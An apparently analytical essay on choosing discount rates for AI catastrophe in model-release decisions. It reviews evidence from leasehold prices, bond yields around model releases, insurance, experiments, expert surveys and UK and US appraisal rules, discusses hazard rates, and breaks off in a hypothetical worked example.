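
Publishing everything could slow the race instead. If every lab shared its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them, and none could get ahead. The hurdle would then fall to the discount rate, as it does under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave out findings, and their releases also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan's model does not include. Publishing one finished model's weights, the choice Commey studies, is far from sharing all findings immediately.

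### Restraint between countries

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), one country leads another by six months, and unilateral restraint works much better, at least for a while. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts global risk from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both pause. The follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from copying the leader, so it slows down when the leader stops. It catches up after about 12 months, so the leader would lose its lead by pausing longer.

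These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes, perhaps because it uses its AI to defend against the other's. If the second country's programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes too, even a 24-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 79% rather than 7%.

A mutual pause lasts only if each side can catch the other cheating in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a country starts cheating in secret, the faster it catches up. After 24 months of compliance, it would need 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12. Gan leaves discounting out of the main calculation but says including it would require more monitoring, because being caught late would hurt the cheating country less.

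## Can a discount rate for AI catastrophe be estimated from data?

The models so far assume their discount rates instead of deriving them from data. But economists estimate discount rates from asset prices and experiments. They also survey experts about the right rate for public projects, and governments prescribe rates to their own analysts. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 that estimates a rate for AI risk found none, though some may exist. The alternative is to borrow a rate from another field.

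### What do very long leases show?

Home leases are unusually useful for estimating long-term discount rates because few assets promise money a century from now. In England, Wales and Singapore, a buyer can own a home forever (a freehold) or for a fixed term (a leasehold), often 99 or 999 years. Leasehold buyers pay for nearly all of the lease up front, and the home goes back to the freeholder when the lease ends. The price difference between a freehold and an otherwise identical leasehold is what buyers will pay today for the use of the home after the lease ends.

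Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, measured the price gap between leaseholds and freeholds using records of all residential sales in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013 and in Singapore from 1995 to 2013. Leases with about 100 years left sold for 10–15% less than comparable freeholds, and leases with 125 to 150 years left sold for 5–8% less. Leases of more than 700 years sold for the same price as freeholds.

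In the simplest model, the gap for a lease with T years left is

e^(-(r - g)T)

where r is the discount rate for rent and g is the yearly growth of rents. If rents grow by 0.5% a year and the gap at 100 years is 12%, r is about 2.6%. Giglio and colleagues conclude that households discount payments more than 100 years away at less than 2.6%. That is low for property. With a return of 6.5% a year and rent growth of 2%, a 100-year lease should cost only about 1% less than a freehold.

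The result stands up well to the obvious objections. Homes on short and long leases rent for the same amount, so the homes on short leases don't seem to be worse. Buyers don't seem to dislike leases as such, since they pay full price for very long ones. Both kinds of home take equally long to sell and have similar buyers.

The 2.6% rate for distant rent is hard to apply to AI catastrophe. Housing as a whole returns 7–9% a year, so people must discount rent over the next few decades at well above 2.6%. In a follow-up, *Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues estimate that the rate for property falls steeply with the time horizon and reaches 2.6% only beyond 100 years. Many of the AI catastrophes under discussion would come much sooner. A harm 20 years away has a weight of 0.59 at 2.6% but only 0.25 at 7%, and the price of a 100-year lease doesn't determine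 which weight applies.

The follow-up also points out that the right rate depends on how risky an investment is. Rents tend to fall in bad times, so investors want a higher return for relying on them. The benefit of restraint that prevents a catastrophe would come when things would otherwise have gone worst, as with insurance. Under standard finance theory, such a benefit has a lower discount rate than rent, but lease prices can't show how much lower.

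Even if the estimate were perfectly corrected for risk and timing, it would still be a discount rate for money. Someone who pays extra for the right to a home's rent in 2126 can sell that right to the next buyer without caring who lives there by then, so the price does not show how buyers weigh the deaths of strangers.

### What would interest rates show about AI?

Bond prices at least reflect current expectations, including those about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the Ramsey rule to predict real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. With pure time preference at 1% and η at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

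Expecting extinction has the same effect, because people who may not live to spend their savings also save less. The prospect of transformative AI should therefore raise long-term interest rates whether the outcome is good or bad. Chow and colleagues support the claim about growth with data on inflation-linked bonds and with long-term forecasts from 89 countries, where higher expected growth goes with higher real rates.

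In the original blog post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Real rates still showed little sign of an AI boom in March 2026, when Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discussed why they did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth forecasts.

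None of this yields a discount rate, because Chow and colleagues assume the rate from the start. They choose values for time preference and η, then infer what investors expect from AI. Estimating the rate instead would require already knowing those expectations. With time preference at 1% and η at 1, a real interest rate of 3% is equally consistent with either expected growth of 2% and no extinction risk, or expected growth of 1% and a 1% yearly extinction risk. Other values for time preference allow still more combinations.

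Uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. In Chow and colleagues' version of the rule for this case, the rate falls by η² times half the variance of growth. With η at 1, an extra four percentage points of expected growth would leave the interest rate unchanged if the standard deviation of yearly growth rose from zero to about 28 percentage points. That is a large increase, but not obviously implausible for a technology that might bring either growth of 30% a year or very little.

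Interest rates could also stay low despite a widely expected boom. If AI brings new goods that people want as much as today's, extra money stays valuable however rich they become, so they have no reason to save less. The prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

### What happened to bonds when labs released new models?

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI news. The July 2026 version examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The theory of Chow and colleagues predicts that yields would rise if the releases raised investors' hopes for growth.

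Other news moves bonds too, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often a fall this large would happen by chance. One test compares the real release dates with random dates from the same years. Another keeps the real dates and shifts the bond yield series backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. They also split the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, moved their median date for general AI earlier or later around the release.

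The table gives their p-values, adjusted for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect and the test's assumptions held.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
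| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The falls cluster around the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. This is decent evidence that AI news moves bond prices, though the sample is small and the result is weaker over the longer window. The result remains statistically significant when any single date is removed, but not when certain combinations of two or three dates are removed.

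The fall in yields has several possible explanations. In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, with η at 2, it could mean that the average release cut expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or that it cut the yearly chance of an event that makes money worthless by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the model multiplies growth by η.

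Both readings look implausible when the falls are added up. Thirty falls of 0.098 points total 2.93 points. If they all lasted, investors in late 2022 must have put the yearly chance of such an event at 2.9% or more, which implies a chance of at least 58% over 30 years. Hardly any investors then behaved as if they believed this. Andrews and Farboodi call their estimates surprisingly large and turn to other explanations.

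AI might make the owners of risky assets richer and everyone else poorer, so that people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less even as the economy grows. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces an abstract by the economist Caleb Maresca describing a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumes that households that are richer when AI arrives control more of the automated labour, which produces one-year interest rates of 10–16%. Maresca's models thus give rates near zero or far above today's, depending on who gains from AI.

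Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that the falls reflect lower expected growth. They suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi find little sign of this in the cost of insuring against a US default, which barely moved around most releases.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) builds on the same method and finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight models. A developer that took its discount rate from the bond market might therefore get a lower rate after a closed release and a higher rate after an open-weight one, even if no one's concern for the future had changed.

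### Why does no asset pay its holder after extinction?

A contract that pays a billion dollars the day after human extinction is worth nothing today, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two, because nobody will be there to collect. Prices can reflect beliefs about an event only if someone values being paid after it happens.

The prospect of extinction does affect the price of an ordinary bond, because it makes repayment less likely to be of any use. Suppose the chance of extinction before the bond matures in T years is q, and nothing else changes. The bond loses a share q of its price, and its yield rises by

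-ln(1 - q)/T

A 1% chance of extinction before a 30-year bond matures adds 0.03 percentage points to its yield, and a 10% chance adds 0.35 points. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points, which would be hard to miss. But changes in inflation, central bank policy and government borrowing could hide the effect of a 10% chance, which is enough to dominate most of the release decisions in the earlier examples.

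A catastrophe that people survive has the opposite effect. Survivors would be poorer and would value each dollar more, so a bond that still pays becomes more attractive and its yield falls. If η is 2 and a catastrophe halves consumption, a dollar afterwards is worth four times as much. A 10% chance of extinction would then lower a bond's price by as much as a 3.3% chance of the lesser catastrophe would raise it, and the yield would be the same whether investors feared both or neither.

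Andrews and Farboodi add that complete abundance could make money worthless too. A bond's price therefore falls by the same amount whether investors expect death or abundance.

An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction alone wouldn't alter the ratio of their prices. That ratio rose around model releases, at least at longer maturities, so beliefs about extinction or abundance can't fully explain the price changes. The test doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is.

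Knowing the probability of catastrophe would still not give a discount rate. The amount a bondholder will pay for a bond reflects his own potential loss of the repayment and the chance to spend it, but not humanity's loss of everyone alive and everyone who would have lived later.

Someone who expects extinction can bet on it in a limited way, by borrowing at a fixed rate and spending the money before the loan falls due. In the theory of Chow and colleagues, this borrowing raises interest rates. But the borrower gains only before the catastrophe, so even this trade doesn't set a market price for what comes after it.

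### Could insurers supply a price?

Insurers price the risk of disasters, including some that have never happened. In 2024, under a US terrorism insurance programme, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amounts of explosive and caesium-137 and the wind direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes this exercise as a model for AI.

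Carpenter and colleagues use a basic insurance model in which disasters arrive at random at a steady average rate and each causes a loss from a known distribution. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average loss gives the expected loss per year. An insurer must know which disasters could happen before it can estimate the rate or the losses, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody knows this for advanced AI. A new drug may damage the liver, but doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it costs. Many of the possible harms from AI have never occurred, and analysts may not have imagined them.

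They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes while insurers, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the process would leave fewer catastrophes unimagined. This could help estimate the hazard rates and losses that a release assessment needs, and it seems more promising than inferring them from bond prices.

An insurance premium contains very little information about the discount rate. Suppose a one-year policy covers a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion, so the expected payout is $10 million. If the loss comes halfway through the year, raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% lowers the present value of that payout by about 2.5%. The insurer's allowance for risk and overheads could easily be larger than that.

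An insurer also cannot pay out more than it owns. If a disaster would bankrupt the insurer, the premium reflects its limited liability as well as the size of the disaster. After extinction, there would be no one to compensate. A high premium for AI cover would be useful evidence of danger, but not of how much weight to give danger in later years.

### Do experiments measure impatience?

Experimenters can estimate people's discount rates by asking them to make choices, typically between a sum of money now and a larger sum in a few weeks, months or years.

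*Individual discount rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) pooled the results of many such experiments. After correcting for publication bias, it put the average discount rate at 33% a year. People were less patient about health than about money, and more patient when the choice involved losses instead of gains.

That average is close to Commey's 35%, but it doesn't support using such a rate for AI. The experiments mostly concern modest rewards to the participant over short periods, and someone who prefers 100 dollars today to 130 next year need not think that a million deaths in 2076 matter less than one death now.

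*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) addresses a much more relevant question. It reports a survey of 3,000 households about programmes that would save lives now or later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply discount rates of about 7.2% a year over the first 25 years, 3.8% over the full 100 years, and only 2.7% between years 25 and 100.

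Such answers are hard to interpret as discount rates. A respondent may expect medicine to improve so much that half of the people in the later programme would survive without it. In his view, the programme would then save three lives in 25 years rather than six, which lowers the implied rate from 7.2% to 4.4%, so the higher figure overstates his impatience. He could also think that no government will keep a promise to save people in 100 years.

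In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) describe the value of a later reward as its size multiplied by a discount factor. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate. From a person's choice, one can therefore infer only the difference between the growth rate and the discount rate, and a person who expects the reward to grow slowly behaves exactly like one who discounts it heavily. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that this may explain why measured discount rates vary so much between goods and predict behaviour outside the laboratory so poorly.

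Poverty can have a similar effect. In one of their examples, people need a minimum income to live on. Someone with an η of 1 who consumes 25% more than that minimum, and whose consumption is growing by 2% a year, will save only if the return is at least ten percentage points above his rate of pure time preference. A rich person with the same η and consumption growth needs a return only two points above it. An experimenter could mistake this for a difference in impatience, although both people have the same time preference. A survey average would then depend partly on how many poor people took part.

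Dread makes discount rates for losses harder to measure. Suppose someone discounts at 5% a year, but each year of waiting for a loss causes him dread equivalent to 7.5% of the loss. Over short delays his measured discount rate is -2.5%, so he would rather take the loss now. Something similar might happen if researchers asked people about AI catastrophe, and a negative rate would then reflect the unpleasantness of waiting as much as concern for the people harmed.

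Tannira and Bettencourt recommend experiments that vary the growth of the reward separately from the risk of never receiving it. Researchers can do this with money in a laboratory, but for AI catastrophe they can only ask hypothetical questions, and respondents will bring their own beliefs about whether it will happen and whether anyone could prevent it. A careful survey could state those assumptions and ask people to accept them. It would be more relevant than any study discussed here, but it would still only describe people's preferences, and a separate argument would be needed to show that a developer should follow them.

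### What do economists and philosophers recommend?

Experts at least know what a social discount rate is for. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 200 of them which rate governments should use for long-term public projects. The median answer was 2%, and over three-quarters found that rate acceptable, though individual recommendations ranged from zero to 10%.

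The agreement is impressive for a subject known for disagreement, but its importance depends on when the harm arrives. In the earlier example of a possible loss of 100 units in 50 years, the break-even probability is 1.6% at a 1% rate, 2.7% at 2%, and 4.5% at 3%. At the lowest recommended rate, zero, it is 1%, and at the highest, 10%, release passes even if the catastrophe is certain.

The experts were thinking of ordinary projects, such as railways or flood defences. Such a project changes the future only slightly, and economists can usually assume that people will become somewhat richer with or without it. A discount rate of 2% fits that assumption. An AI catastrophe might prevent that future, and successful AI might make people far richer than the experts assumed in 2018.

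The discount rate could move far from the survey's median if AI changed economic growth. The median expert put pure time preference at 0.5% and η at 1. With growth of 1.6%, the Ramsey rule gives 2.1%, close to the median recommendation of 2%. If AI raised growth to 20%, the same values would give 20.5%. If a catastrophe made people 1% poorer each year for 50 years, the rate would be -0.5%, and a harm in year 50 would have 1.28 times the weight of the same harm today. The experts might reject both figures, since most of them didn't use the simple Ramsey rule to recommend a rate. But their 2% doesn't carry over to AI either, because no one asked them about such extreme futures.

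Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) surveyed philosophers, who might seem better placed to judge catastrophe, and stated the main result in their paper's title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. This agreement is reassuring for climate policy but less so for AI, because people who agree for different reasons may disagree when the problem changes. One person may accept a 2% discount rate because future people will be richer, while another accepts it as a practical compromise between conflicting duties. Only the first has a clear reason to abandon 2% if future people may be poor or never exist.

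A survey on AI catastrophe could ask these experts separately about extinction, survival in a poorer world, and very fast growth. It would be cheap compared with most AI research, but it would produce informed judgements rather than measurements. The spread between experts would matter at least as much as the median.

### Which rates do governments prescribe?

Government rules have the advantage that officials have to follow them. An official comparing two roads can't choose whichever discount rate favours his own project, and results are comparable because everyone uses the same rate.

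The 2022 edition of the *Green Book*, the UK Treasury's guide to policy appraisal, prescribes a discount rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, then lower rates in steps, down to 1% after 300 years. The 3.5% includes an allowance for catastrophe. The initial rate for effects on health and life is 1.5%, because the growth term doesn't apply to them.

The choice between these two schedules matters more than the steps within each. A harm in year 50 has a weight of about 0.20 on the standard schedule and 0.50 on the one for health. In the example with a possible loss of 100 units, the break-even probability is 5.1% if the loss is money and 2.0% if it is lives. A catastrophe would destroy both, so an analyst would have to separate them before applying the rules. The *Green Book* wasn't written to assess catastrophes, and it could reasonably assume that the government using it would still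 exist at the end of the project.

The US rules on discount rates have changed twice in recent years. From 2003, Circular A-4, the budget office's guide to analysing regulations, set two rates for agencies to use, 3% and 7%. The lower rate was based on the return on government bonds and the higher one on the average return on private capital. A revision in November 2023 replaced them with 2%, largely because real interest rates had fallen. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

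An agency that followed the rules in 2024 would have tolerated at most a 2.7% risk of losing 100 units in year 50. Under the older text, it would have had to report two limits, 4.5% and 33%. Neither change to the rules had anything to do with AI or with new evidence about how people value the future.

Giglio and colleagues note that the older guidance offers a range of 1% to 7% for rules that affect later generations, with the caveat that "for extremely long time periods no comparable private rates exist". Their data on lease prices later provided some of these missing rates, but only for rent.

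A developer could still adopt an official rate by analogy, which would be better than using its own cost of capital. But it would have to choose between 2% and 7%, or between a rate for money and a rate for lives. Because official rates were set for projects such as roads, adopting one wouldn't establish the right rate for AI.

### How do the rates compare?

The table lists the rates in the order they appeared above. Rates for different horizons are not directly comparable. The two entries from bond markets are a prediction and a change in yields, not estimates of how much people discount later harm.

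| Source | Rate | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giglio and colleagues | below 2.6% beyond 100 years | the present price of distant rent | harm in the next few decades, and deaths |
| Chow and colleagues | 31% | the real interest rate if growth reached 30%, given 1% time preference | any independent measure of time preference |
| Andrews and Farboodi | yields fall by about 0.1 percentage points | bond investors' response to new models | the reason for the fall, and any loss after extinction |
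| Carpenter and colleagues | none | a method for estimating the probability and cost of catastrophes | the weight of later years |
| Matousek and colleagues | 33% | choices between earlier and later rewards in experiments | other people's lives, and long delays |
| Cropper and colleagues | 7.2% over 25 years, 3.8% over 100 | hypothetical choices between saving lives now and later | extinction, and what respondents expected to happen anyway |
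| Drupp and colleagues | median 2%, range 0–10% | expert advice on long-term public projects | futures much richer or poorer than expected, or with no people |
| UK *Green Book*, 2022 | 3.5% falling to 1%; 1.5% at first for health | a common rule for public spending | catastrophes that change the whole economy |
| US Circular A-4, 2003 | 3% and 7% | returns on government bonds and private capital | a reason to choose one of the two for AI |
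| US Circular A-4, 2023 | 2% | recent real interest rates | losses that no bond price reflects |

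## Should the chance of catastrophe itself be part of the discount rate?

The UK's standard discount rate of 3.5% includes one percentage point for catastrophe, and there is a good case for including such an allowance. People enjoy a benefit in year t only if the world lasts until then. At a constant hazard rate h, the probability that it does is e^(-ht). Multiplying this by the ordinary discount weight e^(-ρt) gives e^(-(ρ+h)t), so the effective rate is ρ + h. If ρ is 2%, adding a hazard rate of 1% reduces the weight of a benefit in year 50 from 0.37 to 0.22, and the value of 1 unit a year forever from 50 units to 33.

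Even someone who thinks a life in 2126 matters as much as a life today should give less weight to a plan for 2126 if nobody may be left to benefit. Adding the chance of catastrophe to the discount rate accounts for this correctly only if the catastrophe would end the benefits and the decision doesn't change the catastrophe's probability. A decision about a flood defence usually meets both conditions, but a decision about releasing an advanced AI system may meet neither.

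### What did Stern and the Treasury mean to cover?

The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that the British government published in 2006, discounted later generations' welfare by 0.1% a year, solely to account for the possibility that those generations might never exist. It found no other good ethical reason to value their welfare less. A 0.1% rate implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century and a less than 1 in 20,000 chance that humanity survives another 10,000 years. The second figure will seem far too low to anyone who thinks the annual risk might one day fall.

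The allowance in the UK *Green Book* is ten times as large and covers more. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) builds the 3.5% discount rate from 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth. The 1% is for "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. It also includes a small premium because most projects bring the largest benefits when the country is already prosperous.

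The 1% figure is older than this definition. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, traced it to the 2003 edition and four earlier estimates. Only one of the four concerned the end of humanity. The other three started from an individual's chance of dying, which one of them put at 1.18% for 1975. The 2003 edition also mentioned the risk that new technology makes a project obsolete. The allowance therefore combined the risk that humanity ends with the risks that an individual dies or a project fails. Individual death rates are a poor reason to discount the benefits of a bridge, because people's children can still use it after those who paid for it have died.

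Whether the chance of catastrophe raises or lowers the discount rate depends on the kind of catastrophe. According to the UK government, a high allowance for catastrophe means that society should consume more in the near term because of possible "material negative shocks". Freeman and Groom point out that this follows only if society ceases to exist. If people survive in poverty, the rate should be lower, just as the fear of such a catastrophe lowers bond yields.

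Freeman and Groom, whose advice does not bind the Treasury, would take individual deaths and obsolescence out of the allowance and keep the 1% as a premium for ordinary economic risk. For the first 30 years, they would discount projects that bring the most benefit in a disaster, such as pandemic preparedness, at 1.5% instead of 3%. Under their proposed schedules, a benefit in year 50 has a weight of 0.52 for such a project and 0.25 for a standard one. By the same reasoning, restraint that prevents a survivable AI disaster would qualify for the lower rate.

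### Can choices separate impatience from fear?

Suppose a person's savings imply a combined rate of 3% a year. That person could be impatient, or patient but afraid that the world will end. The three rows of the table describe people who would make the same savings choices, because they all give year t the weight e^(-0.03t). The last three columns are in years of life as good as today's.

| ρ | Expected hazard | Value of the future | Value without the danger | Gain from removing the danger |
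|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 0.1% | 33 | 34 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 1% | 33 | 50 | 17 |
| 1% | 2% | 33 | 100 | 67 |

The three would disagree sharply about how much to sacrifice for safety. An analyst who observes only their savings can't tell which row is right, even with better data on savings.

Asking people how likely they think extinction is could separate the two terms in the sum, if they had thought the question through. But people's choices reflect the hazard they believe in, so someone who has never thought about extinction behaves as if h were zero, whatever the real danger. A selfish person's choices also reflect the chance of their own death, which adds a third unknown.

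### What if release changes the hazard?

A release decision can change the hazard. Suppose the hazard is 0.5% a year under restraint, and release raises it to 1.5% but makes every year 20% better. If the hazard is added to a 2% discount rate, the future is worth 1/0.025 = 40 units under restraint and 1.2/0.035 = 34.3 with release, so restraint is better.

An analyst who included an average hazard of 1% in a single discount rate of 3% would get 33.3 units for restraint and 40 for release, and would recommend release. Any other shared rate would give the same recommendation, because the rate cancels and the comparison counts the 20% improvement but not the extra danger of release.

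With a separate hazard for each option, release is better only above a break-even rate of 4.5%. The analyst still has to choose ρ, but the hazard has to come from a model of what each option does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, for example, derives it from how a lab divides its computing power between capability and safety research.

Another problem is that when the hazard is uncertain, adding its average to the discount rate understates the chance of survival. If h is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a year, its average is 5.05%, which implies a 0.6% chance of surviving a century. The true chance is 45%, nearly all of it from the case in which the hazard is low. Freeman and Groom use the same mathematics to explain why uncertain discount rates should fall as the horizon lengthens. If the right rate is equally likely to be 3% or 1%, the correct combined rate starts at 2% but drops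 to 1.57% for benefits a century away.

### Counting one catastrophe twice

Analysts can include the chance of catastrophe in the discount rate or subtract the expected loss from the benefits. Freeman and Groom note that for any adjustment to the rate, there is an adjustment to the expected benefits that gives the same present value. The release in the last example illustrates this.

If no catastrophe could happen, that release would be worth 1.2/0.02 = 60 units. Whenever a catastrophe comes, it destroys the 60 units still ahead. At a hazard of 1.5% and a discount rate of 2%, the expected loss has a present value of 60 × 0.015/0.035 = 25.7 units.

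| Method | Calculation | Value of release |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard in the rate | 1.2/0.035 | 34.3 |
| Expected loss subtracted | 60 - 25.7 | 34.3 |
| Both | 34.3 - 25.7 | 8.6 |

Doing both removes three-quarters of the correct value. Suffering during the catastrophe is a further loss, which the analyst should subtract once. The chance of a catastrophe doesn't belong in the rate if people survive it and the benefits continue afterward.

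A developer can easily make this mistake with an official rate. Borrowing the *Green Book*'s health rate of 1.5% and then modelling extinction separately counts some of the danger twice, because two-thirds of that rate is the catastrophe allowance. If the allowance shrinks over time in proportion to the rest of the rate, removing it raises the weight of lives in year 50 from 0.50 to 0.79. In the earlier example of a possible loss of 100 units in that year, the break-even probability then falls from 2.0% to 1.3%.

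### How far apart are the hazards?

Gan's model of racing labs uses a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. This is equivalent to a total hazard of ln 4, or 1.386. Spread evenly over the 18 months, the hazard is about 0.92 a year, more than 900 times Stern's 0.001.

The table adds each figure to a discount rate of 2%, as if it lasted for ever.

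| Assumption | Yearly hazard | Chance of surviving ten years | Value of the future, in today's years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | 0.001 | 99% | 48 |
| *Green Book* allowance, read as a hazard | 0.01 | 90% | 33 |
| AI Futures Project's example | 0.92 | 0.01% | 1.1 |

Stern's figure is for extinction, while the AI example is for an irreversible loss of human control, which some people might survive. More importantly, the AI Futures Project's figure applies to 18 months, and the future becomes almost worthless only if a planner extends it forever. That planner would give a benefit five years away a weight of less than 1%, and would see little point in safety research that took that long.

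### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that something like this happens to real societies. In their model, people face constant chances of individual death and of extinction, and have no other reason to discount. A selfish person adds the two chances, so if the yearly chance is 1% for individual death and 0.1% for extinction, his discount rate is about 1.1%.

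If a family's size stays constant, someone who cares equally about all its members discounts at only 0.1%, because a birth replaces each death. No births follow extinction, so the risk of extinction stays in the rate however much people care about their descendants.

If people believe extinction is more likely, they become more impatient, and investments in the future look worse to them, including investments in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes. They derive the effect from theory and don't test whether frightened people save less or spend less on prevention. They also think governments currently act as if the risk were about zero. If they are right, governments now neglect prevention because they ignore the danger, and this effect would begin only once governments acknowledged it.

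With a discount rate of 2%, the future is worth 1/(0.02 + h) years, where h is the annual hazard of catastrophe. If the hazard is 0.1%, permanently cutting it by 0.1 percentage points raises that value from 47.6 to 50 years, a gain of 2.4. If the hazard is 10%, the same cut gains only 0.07 years, because the remaining 9.9% annual hazard will probably destroy whatever the cut saves. This pattern does not always hold for larger cuts.

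| Yearly hazard | Gain from removing 0.1 points | Gain from halving the hazard | Gain from removing it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4 years | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 6.0 | 41.7 |

The paradox holds for a small, fixed reduction in the danger, and for investments that don't affect the risk of extinction, such as planting forests. It fails for a measure that removes the whole danger, because such a measure is worth more when the danger is greater. Growiec and Prettner account for this by making an exception for a measure that people believe will lower the risk, since approving it also lets them become more patient. How much that helps depends on how much of the danger the measure removes.

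The paradox is more troubling when the danger has many sources. Suppose ten labs each contribute one percentage point of a 10% yearly hazard. If one lab permanently removes its point, the world gains 0.76 years. Adding up ten separate assessments would give a total gain of 7.6 years, but if all ten labs acted together, the gain would be 41.7 years. Each lab could therefore conclude that restraint is hardly worthwhile, using figures that are correct if the others carry on.

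### What if the danger is temporary?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related argument without a discount rate. He supposes that the risk of extinction is the same every century and asks what people would gain by removing this century's risk. At 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, or five if this one is safe. At 1%, it can expect 99, or 100 if this one is safe, so the gain is one century in both cases. When the risk is higher, there is more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and with a constant risk these two effects cancel. So believing that the risk is high is no reason to think that reducing it this century has enormous value.

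The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will be much lower. If this century's risk is 20% and every later century's is 0.1%, making this century safe gains about 200 centuries instead of one. If the danger lasts ten more centuries, the gain falls to about 22. Thorstad accepts that a large, early fall in risk would answer his argument, but he doubts the reasons people give for expecting one.

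In the AI example, the dangerous period is short enough that the reply matters even to an impatient planner. Suppose restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe over the 18 months from 75% to 65%. With a discount rate of 2%, the gain from restraint depends on how likely catastrophe is after those 18 months.

| Yearly hazard after the 18 months | Gain from restraint, in today's years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.7 |
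| 1% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 92%, as during the 18 months | 0.2 |

Whether Thorstad or his critics are right depends on how far, and how soon, the hazard falls after the dangerous period. The present hazard can't settle the question, since all four rows begin with the same 75%. Growiec and Prettner assume a constant hazard, which rules out the reply.

Nobody has data on the hazard after a transition to highly capable AI. It could fall if safety methods that work on one generation of models also work on the next, or if capable systems help defend against other dangers. It could stay high if each new generation brings a new way to lose control, or if dangerous copies remain in circulation. A delay that only postpones the same 18 months would gain much less than one in which researchers learn how to make those months and the years after them safer.

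## What should a release assessment report instead of a single rate?

No market, survey or government rule establishes a discount rate for AI catastrophe, so readers of an assessment that uses a single rate have to trust the assessor's choice. The assessor could instead report which option is best at each rate, and how the answer changes with the size and timing of the harm. This takes little more work than calculating a single present value, and readers who disagree about the rate can all use the results.

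1. Date every benefit and harm under each option, including when it would stop. Say whether a catastrophe would end the later benefits or leave them in place.
2. Split the rate into its parts. Pure time preference (δ) and η are mostly value judgements, while growth is a forecast. Leave the chance of catastrophe out of the rate if the assessment already counts it elsewhere.
3. Find every break-even rate for each pair of options.
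4. Calculate the result across the whole range of rates, because a decision that switches twice can look the same at both ends.
5. Change the probability and date of the catastrophe together with the rate.
6. State which conclusions hold throughout, and what the others depend on.

Splitting the rate into its parts shows why assessors disagree. Suppose one assessor uses 2% and another 7%, and both set δ at 0.5% and η at 1. The first must expect growth of 1.5% a year and the second 6.5%, so they disagree about growth, which evidence could settle. A third assessor with the same η might also reach 7%, but with growth of 3% and a δ of 4%. That assessor's rate would stay above 4% under any forecast of positive growth.

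If release would greatly change growth, no single discount rate for money suits every option. The assessor should then convert consumption into welfare under each option and discount that welfare at δ.

### A worked example

A hypothetical developer can refuse to release a model, give vetted defenders limited access on the developer's own servers, or publish the weights. One unit is the value of a year's benefits from publishing. A catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, but humanity would survive it. All the numbers are invented.

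| | Refuse | Limited access | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits for ten years | 0 | 0.4 a year | 1 a year |
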